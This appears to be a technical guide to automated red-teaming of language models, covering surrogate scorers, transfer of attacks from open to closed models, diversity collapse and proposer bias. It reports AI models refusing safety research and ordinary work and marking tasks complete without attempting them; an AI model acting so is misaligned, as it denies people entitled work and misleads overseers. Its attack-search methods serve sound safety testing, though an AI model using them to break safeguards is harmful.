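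| How the program chose conversations | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard audit (the auditor decides) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Random choice among the branches | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Value Probe (maximum version) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, forecasting later turns | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

About two thirds of the improvement over the standard audit came from pursuing several conversations at once, since choosing among them at random achieved that much. The probe added 0.08 to 0.11. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which needed 288 extra calls per audit. A tester should therefore always compare a surrogate with random choice inside the same search, or they will credit the surrogate with gains that come from the search's structure.

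Training a probe requires examples of unsafe replies, and a well-behaved target model produces few. Jao and Lampinen solved this by auditing the small 4B model first. They then ran the resulting conversations through a larger model to collect its activations, and reused the judge's scores from the small model's audit. On Gemma 3 12B and 27B, these probes did as well as probes trained on the larger models' own audits. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice. All these models come from one family, and they haven't tested whether a probe transfers to another family.

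Probes make systematic errors too. In earlier experiments, Jao and Lampinen trained probes to distinguish conversations that showed a behaviour from matched ones that didn't. When a separate model had written the versions without the behaviour, the probe ranked the conversation with the behaviour higher in 94% of random pairs made the same way, but in only 51% of pairs made in other ways. It had apparently learned to recognise the other model's style. Training on a mix of examples made in four ways raised the 51% to 72%.

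To guard against such shortcuts, they recommend testing each probe on scenarios it wasn't trained on, and training a second probe on the text that sets up the scenario, before the target model has replied. If the second probe predicts the judge's score, the score depends on the scenario as well as the target model's behaviour.

A linear probe also has a gradient, so gradient search could use it as a score, much as Graham and colleagues used a detector for a hidden trigger. But gradient search would exploit the probe's errors far more than choosing among eight replies does, so the judge would have to check the results often.

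### An open model in place of a closed one

A closed model returns replies but no gradients or activations, so a tester can run the gradient search on an open surrogate model and then try the results on the closed one. The surrogate supplies both the gradient and the score. Running a full 500-step search on the surrogate is an extreme form of the third schedule, because the closed model has no influence until the end. The search may therefore fit the input to details that only the surrogate has.

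The strings that Xu and colleagues optimised on Vicuna mostly failed on commercial models, but the probe-sampling paper reports high success rates between open models. Strings found on Llama-2-7B succeeded 69% of the time on that model, 89% on Vicuna-7B and 86% on Mistral-7B. The higher rates on the other two models suggest that they were easier to attack. We can't tell how much the strings contributed without knowing how often the same requests succeed with no string added.

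A tester should therefore measure how much the stand-in helps. The tester could use 50 of 100 queries to the closed model on the inputs that the stand-in ranks highest, and the other 50 on inputs drawn at random from the same pool. Suppose that in the limerick test, 10 inputs from the first group and 5 from the second produce limericks. The stand-in appears to double the success rate, but the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 points, so the tester needs more queries to be confident.

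The random half also protects against a false sense of safety, because a closed model that resists every input a stand-in selected may still have failures that the stand-in doesn't share.

### Checking agreement during a run

A surrogate that works at the start of a search may fail later, when the candidates have changed. Bhattacharya considers it logical to adjust the frequency of true evaluations to the surrogate's reliability, and the target model can measure that reliability during the run:

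1. Every ten steps, or once per generation, the program draws 32 candidates at random from all those that the surrogate has scored. It has to draw them before filtering, because a sample of survivors can't reveal good candidates that the filter discards.
2. The target model evaluates all 32, and the program computes Spearman's correlation with the standard formula.
3. The program records whether the target model's best candidate is among the surrogate's top eight. By chance, this happens 25% of the time.
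4. The program averages the last ten correlations. A single one has a standard error of about 0.18 when the rankings are unrelated, and the average of ten has one of about 0.06.
5. If the average is close to zero, or the best candidate is in the top eight no more often than chance, the program stops using the surrogate and returns to full evaluation.
6. Throughout the run, the program keeps the best truly evaluated candidate, whatever the surrogate predicts for it.

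A tester can roughly compare the average with the thresholds of Hanawa and colleagues, who measured accuracy as the share of pairs ranked in the right order. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, an accuracy of 0.57 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, and GPT-2's correlation of 0.45 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.65. Because a language model's errors are systematic, a tester should require a correlation clearly above 0.21 before running several steps on the surrogate alone.

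For such runs, Lim uses a rule from numerical optimisation that adjusts the limit on how far the search can go before the next true evaluation. The program divides the actual improvement by the predicted one. If the ratio is 0.25 or less, it cuts the limit to a quarter. If the ratio is above 0.75 and the search has reached the limit, it doubles the limit. In gradient search, the limit could be a number of steps on the draft model. Suppose the limit is eight steps, and over those steps the draft model's loss falls by 0.8 while the target model's falls by only 0.1. The ratio is 0.125, so the next run would have a limit of two steps. If the target model's loss had fallen by 0.7, the next limit would be 16. No one appears to have tested the rule on text.

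All these checks compare the surrogate with the score, which may itself be wrong. So every few hundred steps, the judge should examine the target model's replies to some candidates the filter kept and some it discarded. If failures are equally common in both groups, the filter saves computation but doesn't help find unsafe behaviour.

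## Keeping the attacks from becoming alike

A search can find more failures every round while its attacks narrow to near-copies of a few, a problem called diversity collapse. In the limerick test, a hundred successful inputs that all begin "For my grandmother's birthday" reveal one weakness, and a developer who fixes it learns nothing about the others. The proposer may keep returning to the same forms, the reward may be higher for one kind of attack, or other kinds may disappear by chance. These causes have different remedies, so the tester should identify the cause first.

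### Proposers that repeat themselves

A proposer can narrow a search even when nothing selects among its outputs. *Mutation Without Variation* reports experiments with 150 chains of rewrites, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three small starting programs. In each chain, a language model rewrote the program 300 times in a row, and the researchers accepted every valid rewrite without scoring it. Any narrowing therefore had to come from the model and its prompt.

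The researchers counted the distinct skeletons in each chain, where a skeleton is a program's structure with the actions, directions and conditions left blank. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93% of its rewrites returned to a structure it had already used. Classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143 skeletons per chain. Some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

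The comparison isn't entirely even, because some of the instructions asked for slight changes, while classical mutation could replace much of a program in one step. But 300 small changes in random directions would also lead far from the starting program, so small steps alone don't explain why the model kept coming back.

The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. A prompt asking for "exploratory modifications" averaged 140 skeletons over 30 chains, about as many as classical mutation, while one asking for "a small mutation" averaged 1.7. Prompts that looked alike often gave very different results, so a tester can't choose one just by reading it. The number also varied by model. With the same four prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning as many as 225, though each pairing of model and prompt had only one chain.

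These were small programs in an artificial language, and attacks in ordinary prose may behave differently, but the test is easy to repeat. A tester can have a proposer rewrite one input 300 times without scoring the results, then count the kinds of input it produces. This costs about $2 at 0.7 cents per call. The prompt that produces the most variety isn't necessarily the best one, because large edits are also less likely to improve on the parent.

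### Rewards that favour a few attacks

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a proposer by reinforcement learning against a target model that was also learning to refuse its attacks. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same behaviour, using embeddings of whole texts instead of single tokens. Dividing this distance by its value before training gives a ratio, where 1 means no narrowing. After 24 rounds, the ratios for the three runs were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63.

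A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. In each round, the proposer wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours. A judge marked each attack as a success or a failure, and this mark was the only reward. Training made the successful attacks in each group of 16 more likely and the failed ones less likely. The table compares three versions of the training, with success always measured against the original target model.

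| Training | Diversity ratio, round 12 | Diversity ratio, round 24 | Successful attacks, round 12 | Successful attacks, round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model also trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Target model fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Target model also trained, proposer's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

Attacks became alike soonest when the target model was fixed, so collapse doesn't require a changing target. Training the target delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Halving the learning rate preserved more diversity, but this was partly because the proposer had learned less. In rounds where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, the average ratios were 0.87, 0.64 and 0.71, in the order of the table.

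Each version was run only once, and chance had a large effect early on. The first two versions were identical for the first two rounds, before the target was first updated, yet their ratios had already reached 0.92 and 1.07. The gap at round 12 could therefore be partly luck. The results at round 24 are more reliable, because the ratios of the three earlier runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 by then.

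The follow-up also shows how the narrowing happened. From the first round, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, with 70% to 93% as much spread. An attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one resembling an earlier failure. In the last four rounds of the first version, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words.

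That opening had only a modest advantage. In rounds 19 to 24, attacks that used the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. But even this is enough to take over a search. Suppose 10% of attacks start with some opening, and each round copies the previous round's successes in proportion to their number. The odds of the opening then grow by a factor of 0.62/0.52, or 1.19, per round:

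$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times1.19^{24}\approx7.6,$$

which means that 88% of attacks use it after 24 rounds. The search would have dropped the other openings even though they still worked about half the time.

Tava didn't measure whether each update made particular attacks more likely, so this explanation rests on correlations. The study also used only one judge, and if that judge scored replies to the common opening too highly, the proposer was converging on a false optimum. A search with an untrained proposer should narrow in a similar way, because selection copies successful inputs, but the study didn't test this.

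### Variety lost by chance

Variety can also disappear even when no attack has an advantage. Biologists call this genetic drift, and it affects estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which language-model crossover resembles.

Suppose half of the inputs in the limerick test mention a birthday, and this doesn't affect whether they succeed. The program picks ten winners, and by chance six of them mention a birthday. If the next round imitates the winners, about 60% of its inputs will mention one. The share keeps changing by chance each round, with nothing to return it to 50%, until it reaches 0% or 100% and stays there.

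If *p* is the share of inputs with the feature, *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much variation is left. With *μ* winners, the next share *p′* has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*μ*, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,[p'(1-p')]=\Big(1-\frac1\mu\Big)\,p(1-p).$$

Each round removes on average a fraction 1/*μ* of the variation, where *μ* is the number of winners per round. With 10 winners, 0.9<sup>24</sup>, or about 8%, of the variation remains after 24 rounds. The figure is 62% with 50 winners and 89% with 200.

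This calculation assumes that each round relearns the distribution from scratch. Tava's proposers trained on up to 512 attacks per round and changed gradually, so drift was probably a minor cause there. Drift should matter more in a search that keeps ten inputs and has the proposer imitate them, though this is inferred from evolutionary computation and lacks a direct test on language models.

Repeating a run helps separate the effect of the reward, which should push every run in the same direction, from chance, which should favor different features in different runs. In Tava's first study, attacks framed as fiction or as hypothetical questions became more common in all three runs, rising from 11% to 18% of successes after the first round to 79%, 63% and 32% after the last. The reward probably set the direction, and chance may have affected how far each run went.

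| Cause | How to test for it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer repeats itself | Let it rewrite one input many times without selection | A different prompt or model |
| The reward favours a few attacks | Compare the spread of successful attacks with that of all attacks | A reward for difference, an archive by kind, or retraining a copy of the target model |
| Chance removes the others | Repeat the run and see whether other features take over | More survivors per round, or separate populations |

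### Measures that disagree

Testers usually measure diversity by word overlap, embedding distance or the number of strategies. Each of these measures can make a narrow search look varied.

Word overlap can miss a collapse in diversity, because attacks can use the same opening and the same idea and still share few exact phrases. Tava compared the three-word sequences in attacks on the same behaviour. The attacks had very few in common at the start, and this barely changed over 24 rounds, while the embedding distance between them fell by almost half in two of the three versions.

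Embedding distance has the opposite problem. It reacts to things that don't matter, most of all the topic. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of attacks that shared a harmful request, a strategy or both.

| What the two attacks share | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Request and strategy | 0.717 |
| Request only | 0.649 |
| Strategy only | 0.347 |

Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by only 0.07, while changing the request lowered it by 0.37. A proposer that uses one template for 500 requests can therefore appear diverse. To correct for this, Song and colleagues removed request-identifying information from the embeddings before measuring distance. The table shows the effect on three methods, using requests from AdvBench, another public set.

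| Method | Average distance | After removing the request |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 0.408 | 0.259 |
| CoFiBreak | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| ADV-LLM | 0.305 | 0.004 |

ADV-LLM seems about three quarters as diverse as Crescendo before the correction, but has almost no diversity left after it. The correction also moves CoFiBreak ahead of Crescendo, but this comparison favours CoFiBreak because its training rewarded distance measured in much the same way.

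Tava avoided the topic problem by comparing only attacks on the same behaviour, but length still affected the result. Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, and attacks grew longer during training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ratios in the first study rose from 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Length therefore explains some of the narrowing, though most of it remains.

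Added text can also make attacks look more different than they are. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) penalised long attacks because their proposer could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text. In a combined search, the gradient step often appends a string of unreadable tokens, so the tester should measure the diversity of the proposals with those tokens removed.

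Counting strategies comes closer to measuring what a tester wants to know, but it can miss attacks becoming more alike within a strategy. In one of the runs that Tava reanalysed, the proposer came to use its strategies more evenly. The sum of their squared shares, which is 1 when every attack uses the same strategy, fell from 0.400 to 0.277. Over the same period, attacks with the same strategy and behaviour became more alike, and the average distance between them fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

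The number of strategies found also grows with the number of successful attacks, so a fair comparison uses the same number of successes from each search. Song and colleagues put each method's successful attacks in 80 random orders and counted the distinct strategies seen after each attack. They used a list of 397 strategies, separate from the one used in training. For the same number of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, a similar method without a diversity reward.

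The Vendi score, a measure from machine learning, gives an effective number of different items without needing labels. It starts from a table of similarities between *n* inputs, divides it by *n*, finds the eigenvalues *λ<sub>i</sub>* and computes

$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score is 1 for ten identical inputs and 10 for ten inputs with nothing in common. It can also distinguish sets that have the same average distance between inputs. If ten inputs form two groups of five exact copies, and the groups have nothing in common, the average distance is 5/9 and the Vendi score is 2. If all ten inputs instead differ from one another by 5/9, the average distance is the same but the Vendi score is 6. Like the average distance, the Vendi score depends on the embeddings, so it has the same problems with topic and length.

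A tester should use at least two of these measures and read roughly 20 successful attacks. Beutel and colleagues found that one method's attacks seemed highly diverse by their metrics but looked much the same to a human reader.

### Rewarding difference

The most direct remedy is to reward a proposer for attacks that differ from earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write a varied list of goals, and the proposer then wrote several attacks in a row for each goal. Each attack after the first earned a reward of 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier one. As in CoFiBreak, they removed the goal from the embeddings before measuring similarity. They multiplied this reward by the reward for success, so the proposer couldn't score well by neglecting either.

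The table shows their results against GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model. Style diversity is the distance after removing the goal.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Training for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Training with a penalty for resembling earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

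The full method recovered much of the diversity but lowered the success rate by 17 points. Success rates varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points for the full method and 42 for the penalty method. They also count any unsafe reply, even one unrelated to the goal. When judged on whether replies met the specific goal, the full method succeeded only 3% of the time. The proposer had made little use of the list meant to vary its attacks.

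CoFiBreak has two diversity rewards, which an attack can earn only if it exceeds a threshold for harmfulness. The first favours strategies that few other attacks in the group use. An attack that uses a single strategy earns −ln *p̄*, where *p̄* is the strategy's average share among the group's eligible attacks. The reward is 0.7 for a strategy with a 50% share and 3.0 for one with a 5% share. The second reward favours new wording and framing by comparing the attack with others in its group and with attacks from earlier in training.

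Song and colleagues tested the parts on 30 requests, with five attacks per request.

| Version | Success rate, one attempt | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| Without the strategy reward | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| Without the wording reward | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Threshold set to zero | 41.3% | 0.321 |

With so few requests, the smaller differences in success could be due to chance. The drop without a meaningful threshold is larger, perhaps because varied failures are easier to produce than varied successes. Too much weight on diversity also did harm. When the researchers roughly doubled the weight, the share of requests with at least one success in five attempts fell from 93% to 73%.

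More varied attacks may also work on more target models. CoFiBreak and SEMA both trained against Llama-3.1-8B. On Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak succeeded within ten attempts on 71.0% of AdvBench requests and SEMA on 24.4%. But SEMA did better on GPT-5-mini, with 26.9% to CoFiBreak's 20.0%. Calls to other models during training cost about $24 per run, and the trained proposer runs without them.

A diversity reward can also break training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed set written by the untrained proposer. In one configuration, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised both diversity and success on new goals. In the configuration that had worked best without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the proposer hardly ever succeeded. The paper weighted the diversity and success rewards equally and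 suggests that tuning might fix the problem. Comparing attacks with a fixed set is also risky, because a proposer could earn the diversity reward by writing the same unusual attack every time.

### An archive with a place for each kind

The search can stop different kinds of attack from competing with each other, instead of rewarding attacks for being different. Rainbow Teaming, a system from 2024, does this with a grid that has one row for each type of harm and one column for each style of attack. A new attack competes only with those in its own cell, so a strong attack in one style can't displace a weaker one in another. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this quality-diversity search.

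Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used a grid of 14 types of harm and 11 styles, or 154 cells, to train proposers:

1. The program picks a cell, and a proposer writes an attack for it.
2. The target model replies.
3. Judges estimate the probability that the reply is unsafe, that it involves the chosen type of harm, and that the attack has the chosen style. The reward is the product of the three.
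4. The attack goes into the cell that it fits best. If that cell is full, it replaces the weakest attack there, provided it scores higher.

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. An attack that succeeds in the wrong style therefore receives a low reward. Four proposers each specialise in some of the styles, and the program reassigns the styles every 400 steps based on which ones each proposer uses most often.

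Wang and colleagues report that this method filled 27.63% more of the grid than earlier methods and raised the total score of the best attacks across all cells by 25.97%. The training rewarded attacks for fitting the grid, so a comparison on the same grid favours the method. The total score can also be misleading. With one attack per cell, 154 weak attacks scoring 0.4 each total 61.6, which is more than the 57 from 60 strong attacks scoring 0.95 each. A tester should instead report the number of cells with a confirmed failure.

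The grid takes more evaluations than a search for a single best attack. Twenty attempts per cell requires 3,080 replies from the target model, each with a judgement of harm and style. The grid also preserves only the differences its designers listed, so it has no column for an unlisted style, and two attacks in different cells can still share a template.

In a combined search, gradient search can take the best proposals from each cell. If it changes a proposal's own words, the program should classify the result again before storing it.

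### Closing off attacks that the search has found

Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on whatever earns the highest reward. A GFlowNet is a training method that instead aims to produce each attack with a probability that depends on its reward. In red-teaming, the target probability is

$$p(x)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a reference model, *r* is the reward and *β* sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose three kinds of attack are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. With *β* = 0.1, they should make up 71%, 26% and 4% of the output. With *β* = 0.5, the shares are 42%, 35% and 23%.

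These shares describe a perfectly trained proposer, but a real one has to find each kind of attack first. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that GFlowNet proposers often settled on a few kinds that were easy to find. The proposers' attacks could be far apart in embedding space and still fall into a few categories of harm. In one example, the proposer kept generating questions about how to find someone's home address.

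To keep finding different attacks, the program periodically trains a copy of the target model to refuse every attack found so far, so the old ones stop working. It then resets the proposer to its original weights and starts again against the retrained copy. Diversity rose with each round for about five rounds, then levelled off. The retraining took 1 hour and 18 minutes, in addition to the 22 and a half hours spent training the proposer.

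Yun and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary GFlowNet by training target models to refuse the attacks from one method, then attacking them with the other. Attacks from their method succeeded 31.28% of the time against models trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against models trained on theirs. Their method had apparently found nearly everything that the other had, and more. The same classifier supplied the rewards and judged the results, so some of these successes may be its mistakes.

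Tava also retrained the target model, but this only delayed the narrowing. Each retraining took about 12 steps, and the proposer kept its weights throughout. Resetting the proposer may explain the two studies' different results, but they differ in too many other ways to be sure.

This remedy requires access to the target model's weights, which a tester running gradient search already has. But the retrained copy is no longer the model under test, so the tester has to rerun every failure on the original before counting it.

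### Separate populations

The remedies so far mainly change the reward. A search can also limit the effect of chance by dividing its pool into populations that evolve separately, such as ADAPT's three groups or the random walks of Einstein and colleagues.

The earlier calculation shows why separate pools help. One pool with 50 survivors per round keeps 62% of its variation after 24 rounds. If the 50 are split into five separate pools of 10, each pool keeps only 8%, but the pools drift in different directions, so together they keep an average of 82%.

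Separating populations does little to keep their attacks different when the reward pushes them all the same way. Tava's three runs were completely separate, and hypothetical framing still became more common in every one. In that case, the populations need different proposers or different tasks, such as the styles that Wang and colleagues assign to their proposers. Occasionally copying a good input from one population to another can speed up the search, but frequent copying effectively merges them into one population.

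### When narrowing is useful

A search has to narrow to some extent. Gradient search is useful because it concentrates on one input, and the best optimisers in the study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues gradually settled in one region. Near-copies of a promising attack are the right thing to try when a tester wants to know whether the target model can fail on a particular behaviour. They can also help a developer see how far a known weakness extends.

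Narrowing does more harm when the tester wants to list the target model's weaknesses or collect examples for training it to refuse. In those cases, the search should record each successful attack and its type immediately, so that later rounds can't lose it.

Stopping earlier may be the easiest remedy. By round 8 in the first version of Tava's follow-up, the proposer had at least one success in eight attempts on 24 of 26 test behaviours, and its diversity ratio was still 1.1. The next 16 rounds added the last two behaviours and made individual attacks more reliable, but cut the ratio to 0.55. A tester who needed one failure per behaviour could have stopped at round 8. Saving the proposer's weights every few rounds lets testers return to an earlier version.

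### Reading the log

The success rate can rise whether the search is progressing or its attacks are becoming alike. Tava's measure of success in any of eight attempts reached 100% in every run, after which it could not show further change. The log should therefore record diversity alongside success, measured the same way every few rounds. For its measurements, Tava used eight new attacks on each of 26 behaviours not used in training.

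Suppose 40 of 200 inputs in the limerick test succeed in round 5 and 120 in round 15. A reader checks 20 random successes from each round and finds nine kinds of request in round 5 and three in round 15. The most common opening appears in 15% of the successes in round 5 and 80% in round 15. The search has tripled its successes by repeating similar attacks, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

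| What the log shows | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises, and new kinds of success keep appearing | Progress, even if the average distance falls | Continue |
| Success rises, but new kinds stop appearing and one opening spreads | Collapse onto an attack that works | Store the successes, then close off that attack or start a new population |
| Success stays flat while diversity falls | Drift, or a proposer that repeats itself | Keep more survivors, or change the prompt |
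| Diversity rises while success falls | Too much reward for difference | Lower its weight, or reward only attacks that succeed |
| Success rises for the search's judge but not for a second judge | A false optimum | Correct the score before continuing |

A single reading of the diversity ratio isn't enough to act on. In one of Tava's first runs, the ratio fell to 0.66 after 16 rounds and recovered to 0.83 two rounds later. In two of the runs, it rose above 1 early on before falling. Tava therefore looked for three readings in a row in which the ratio's whole confidence interval was below 0.75. That limit is a convention, and applying it strictly can miss a real decline. With the halved learning rate, for example, the ratio had dropped by about 30% after 24 rounds, but its interval still reached 0.78.

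The first study also set rules in advance for stopping a run that had broken down. A run would end if any of these happened:

- more than 20% of its attacks were invalid in each of three consecutive rounds;
- success within eight attempts had reached 50% but was then 10% or lower at four consecutive checks;
- six consecutive rounds gave the proposer too few useful examples to train on.

All three runs lost more than a third of their diversity, but none triggered these rules. A search can therefore pass every ordinary check while its attacks become alike.

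## Finding what the proposer leaves out

A search can keep its attacks varied throughout and still miss a whole class of failures. In the limerick test, a proposer might write requests about birthdays, football and tax returns, in the voices of teachers, poets and pirates. These would score well on many measures of diversity. But if every request is ordinary English prose, the search can't find that the target model writes limericks when someone asks in Welsh or in the cells of a table.

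A search has proposer bias when it misses failures that its proposer seldom or never suggests. Unlike collapse, which develops during a search, proposer bias is present from the first proposal. Diversity measures don't detect it because they only compare the attacks in the pool with each other.

### The arithmetic of a rare proposal

Suppose a proposer suggests a certain kind of input with probability *p*, and the target model always fails on it. The chance that *n* independent proposals include at least one is

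$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, a search with 10,000 proposals has about a 10% chance of finding the failure. The table shows what happens when the tester gives a tenth of the budget to other proposers.

| How the tester spends 10,000 proposals | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|
| All on the usual proposer | 10% |
| 1,000 on a second proposer that suggests the input once in 1,000 | 66% |
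| 1,000 on a second proposer with the same habits as the first | 10% |
| 200 on each of five others, one of which suggests the input once in 1,000 | 26% |

The usual proposer alone would need about 109,000 proposals to have a 66% chance of finding the input. Moving a tenth of the budget to the second proposer slightly lowers the chance of finding inputs that only the usual proposer suggests. If the usual proposer suggests such an input once in 10,000 proposals, the chance of finding it falls from 63% to 59%.

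The benefit of adding a second proposer depends on its habits differing from the first's, so it matters where a proposer's habits come from and how many of them other models share.

### Habits that models share

Language models repeat themselves even when a request has many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The cause is unclear, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may train on overlapping data, including text written by other models.

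Part of this similarity comes from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

They also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The answers contained 36 other comparisons, most of them rare, and 26 of these appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. A tester could therefore try asking a proposer for a list of different approaches instead of a single attack, although this experiment didn't involve red-teaming.

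Unlike those two studies, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) collected answers from people as well as models, using standardised creativity tests. Answers from different models resembled each other much more than answers from different people did, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

To see what changes when a tester switches models, it helps to look at more than one kind of similarity. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures and put each on a common scale:

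$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}.$$

*D*<sub>intra</sub> is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same request, *D*<sub>inter</sub> is the distance between answers from two models, and *D*<sub>random</sub> is the distance between randomly paired answers. If *N* is 1, switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. If *N* is 0, the two models' answers are as far apart as random pairs.

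| What the measure compares | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |

The embedding figure probably overstates the similarity, because embeddings correlated less closely with people's judgements of meaning (0.42) than the sentence comparison did (0.61). But *N* is high on both measures, so a new proposer may change the wording and layout of attacks more than the ideas behind them. Between 2024 and 2026, models in five families came to repeat themselves more on most of the measures that changed, but different models became less alike on most of them.

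Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second, larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised agreement there by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture by about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors. This complicates red-teaming because more capable models make better proposers.

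Those models are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of 87% for 15 models. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared habits may therefore hurt a panel of judges, which usually decides by majority vote, more than a set of proposers, since a search needs only one of them to suggest the right input. Some of the 98.4% must come from lucky guesses, though, because the 15 models were choosing among a few answers.

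### Refusals and softened proposals

Safety training adds gaps that depend on the topic, because a proposer may refuse to write an attack or write a milder one than the tester asked for. Panfilov and colleagues note that safety-trained models typically refuse to red-team, so earlier studies tended to use proposers with little safety training. Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model, trained without the usual refusals, for early experiments with GPT-Red. Most outside testers don't have access to such a model.

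Measured refusal rates range from near zero to high. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests models on the stages of a security test, found 6 refusals (0.93%) in 648 runs of the stages most likely to cause them. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models a total of 400 times and found no refusal that lasted past one reminder that the test was authorised. An earlier draft had reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude, but the program had counted failures of an overloaded service as refusals. A tester should read a sample of supposed refusals before trusting the count.

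Refusals were much more common in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety research, such as work to reduce self-preservation in models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less often. Sonnet 4.5 also refused some of the institute's real work, including a request to format the text of the test scenarios. The institute didn't test these models as red-teaming proposers, and they are about a year old, but the results show that refusal rates can differ sharply even between models from one developer.

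Some refusals were hard to spot. When Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 worked without a user, they often marked a task as complete without attempting it. A program that counts only explicit refusals would miss these cases.

A low overall refusal rate can also hide a large gap. Suppose a search covers 50 behaviours equally, and the proposer refuses 1% of requests. If all the refusals concern one behaviour, the proposer is refusing half of the requests for it. *PentestEval* reran refused tasks and left the refusals out of its scores, which makes sense when measuring ability. In a search, retrying silently would hide the gap. The program should record refusals by behaviour, and the tester can give the affected behaviours to another proposer or to a human writer.

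Softening doesn't show up as a refusal in the log, and none of these studies measured it. A person can check for it by comparing about 30 proposals per behaviour with their instructions and marking any whose request is milder than instructed.

### Instructions, examples and ability

A proposer also tends to follow whatever examples it receives. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gave its proposer a list of starting strategies, one of which was to write in another language. The paper reports that this led to some attacks in other languages, even though the researchers didn't explicitly train for this. Without that item, the search might have stayed in English. Wallace and colleagues also found that a few examples or some general guidance could strongly steer GPT-Red.

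This makes instructions the easiest source of bias to correct, but only for gaps the tester has thought of. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people found some strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns, that automated systems hadn't produced on their own. Other researchers could then add these strategies to a proposer's instructions.

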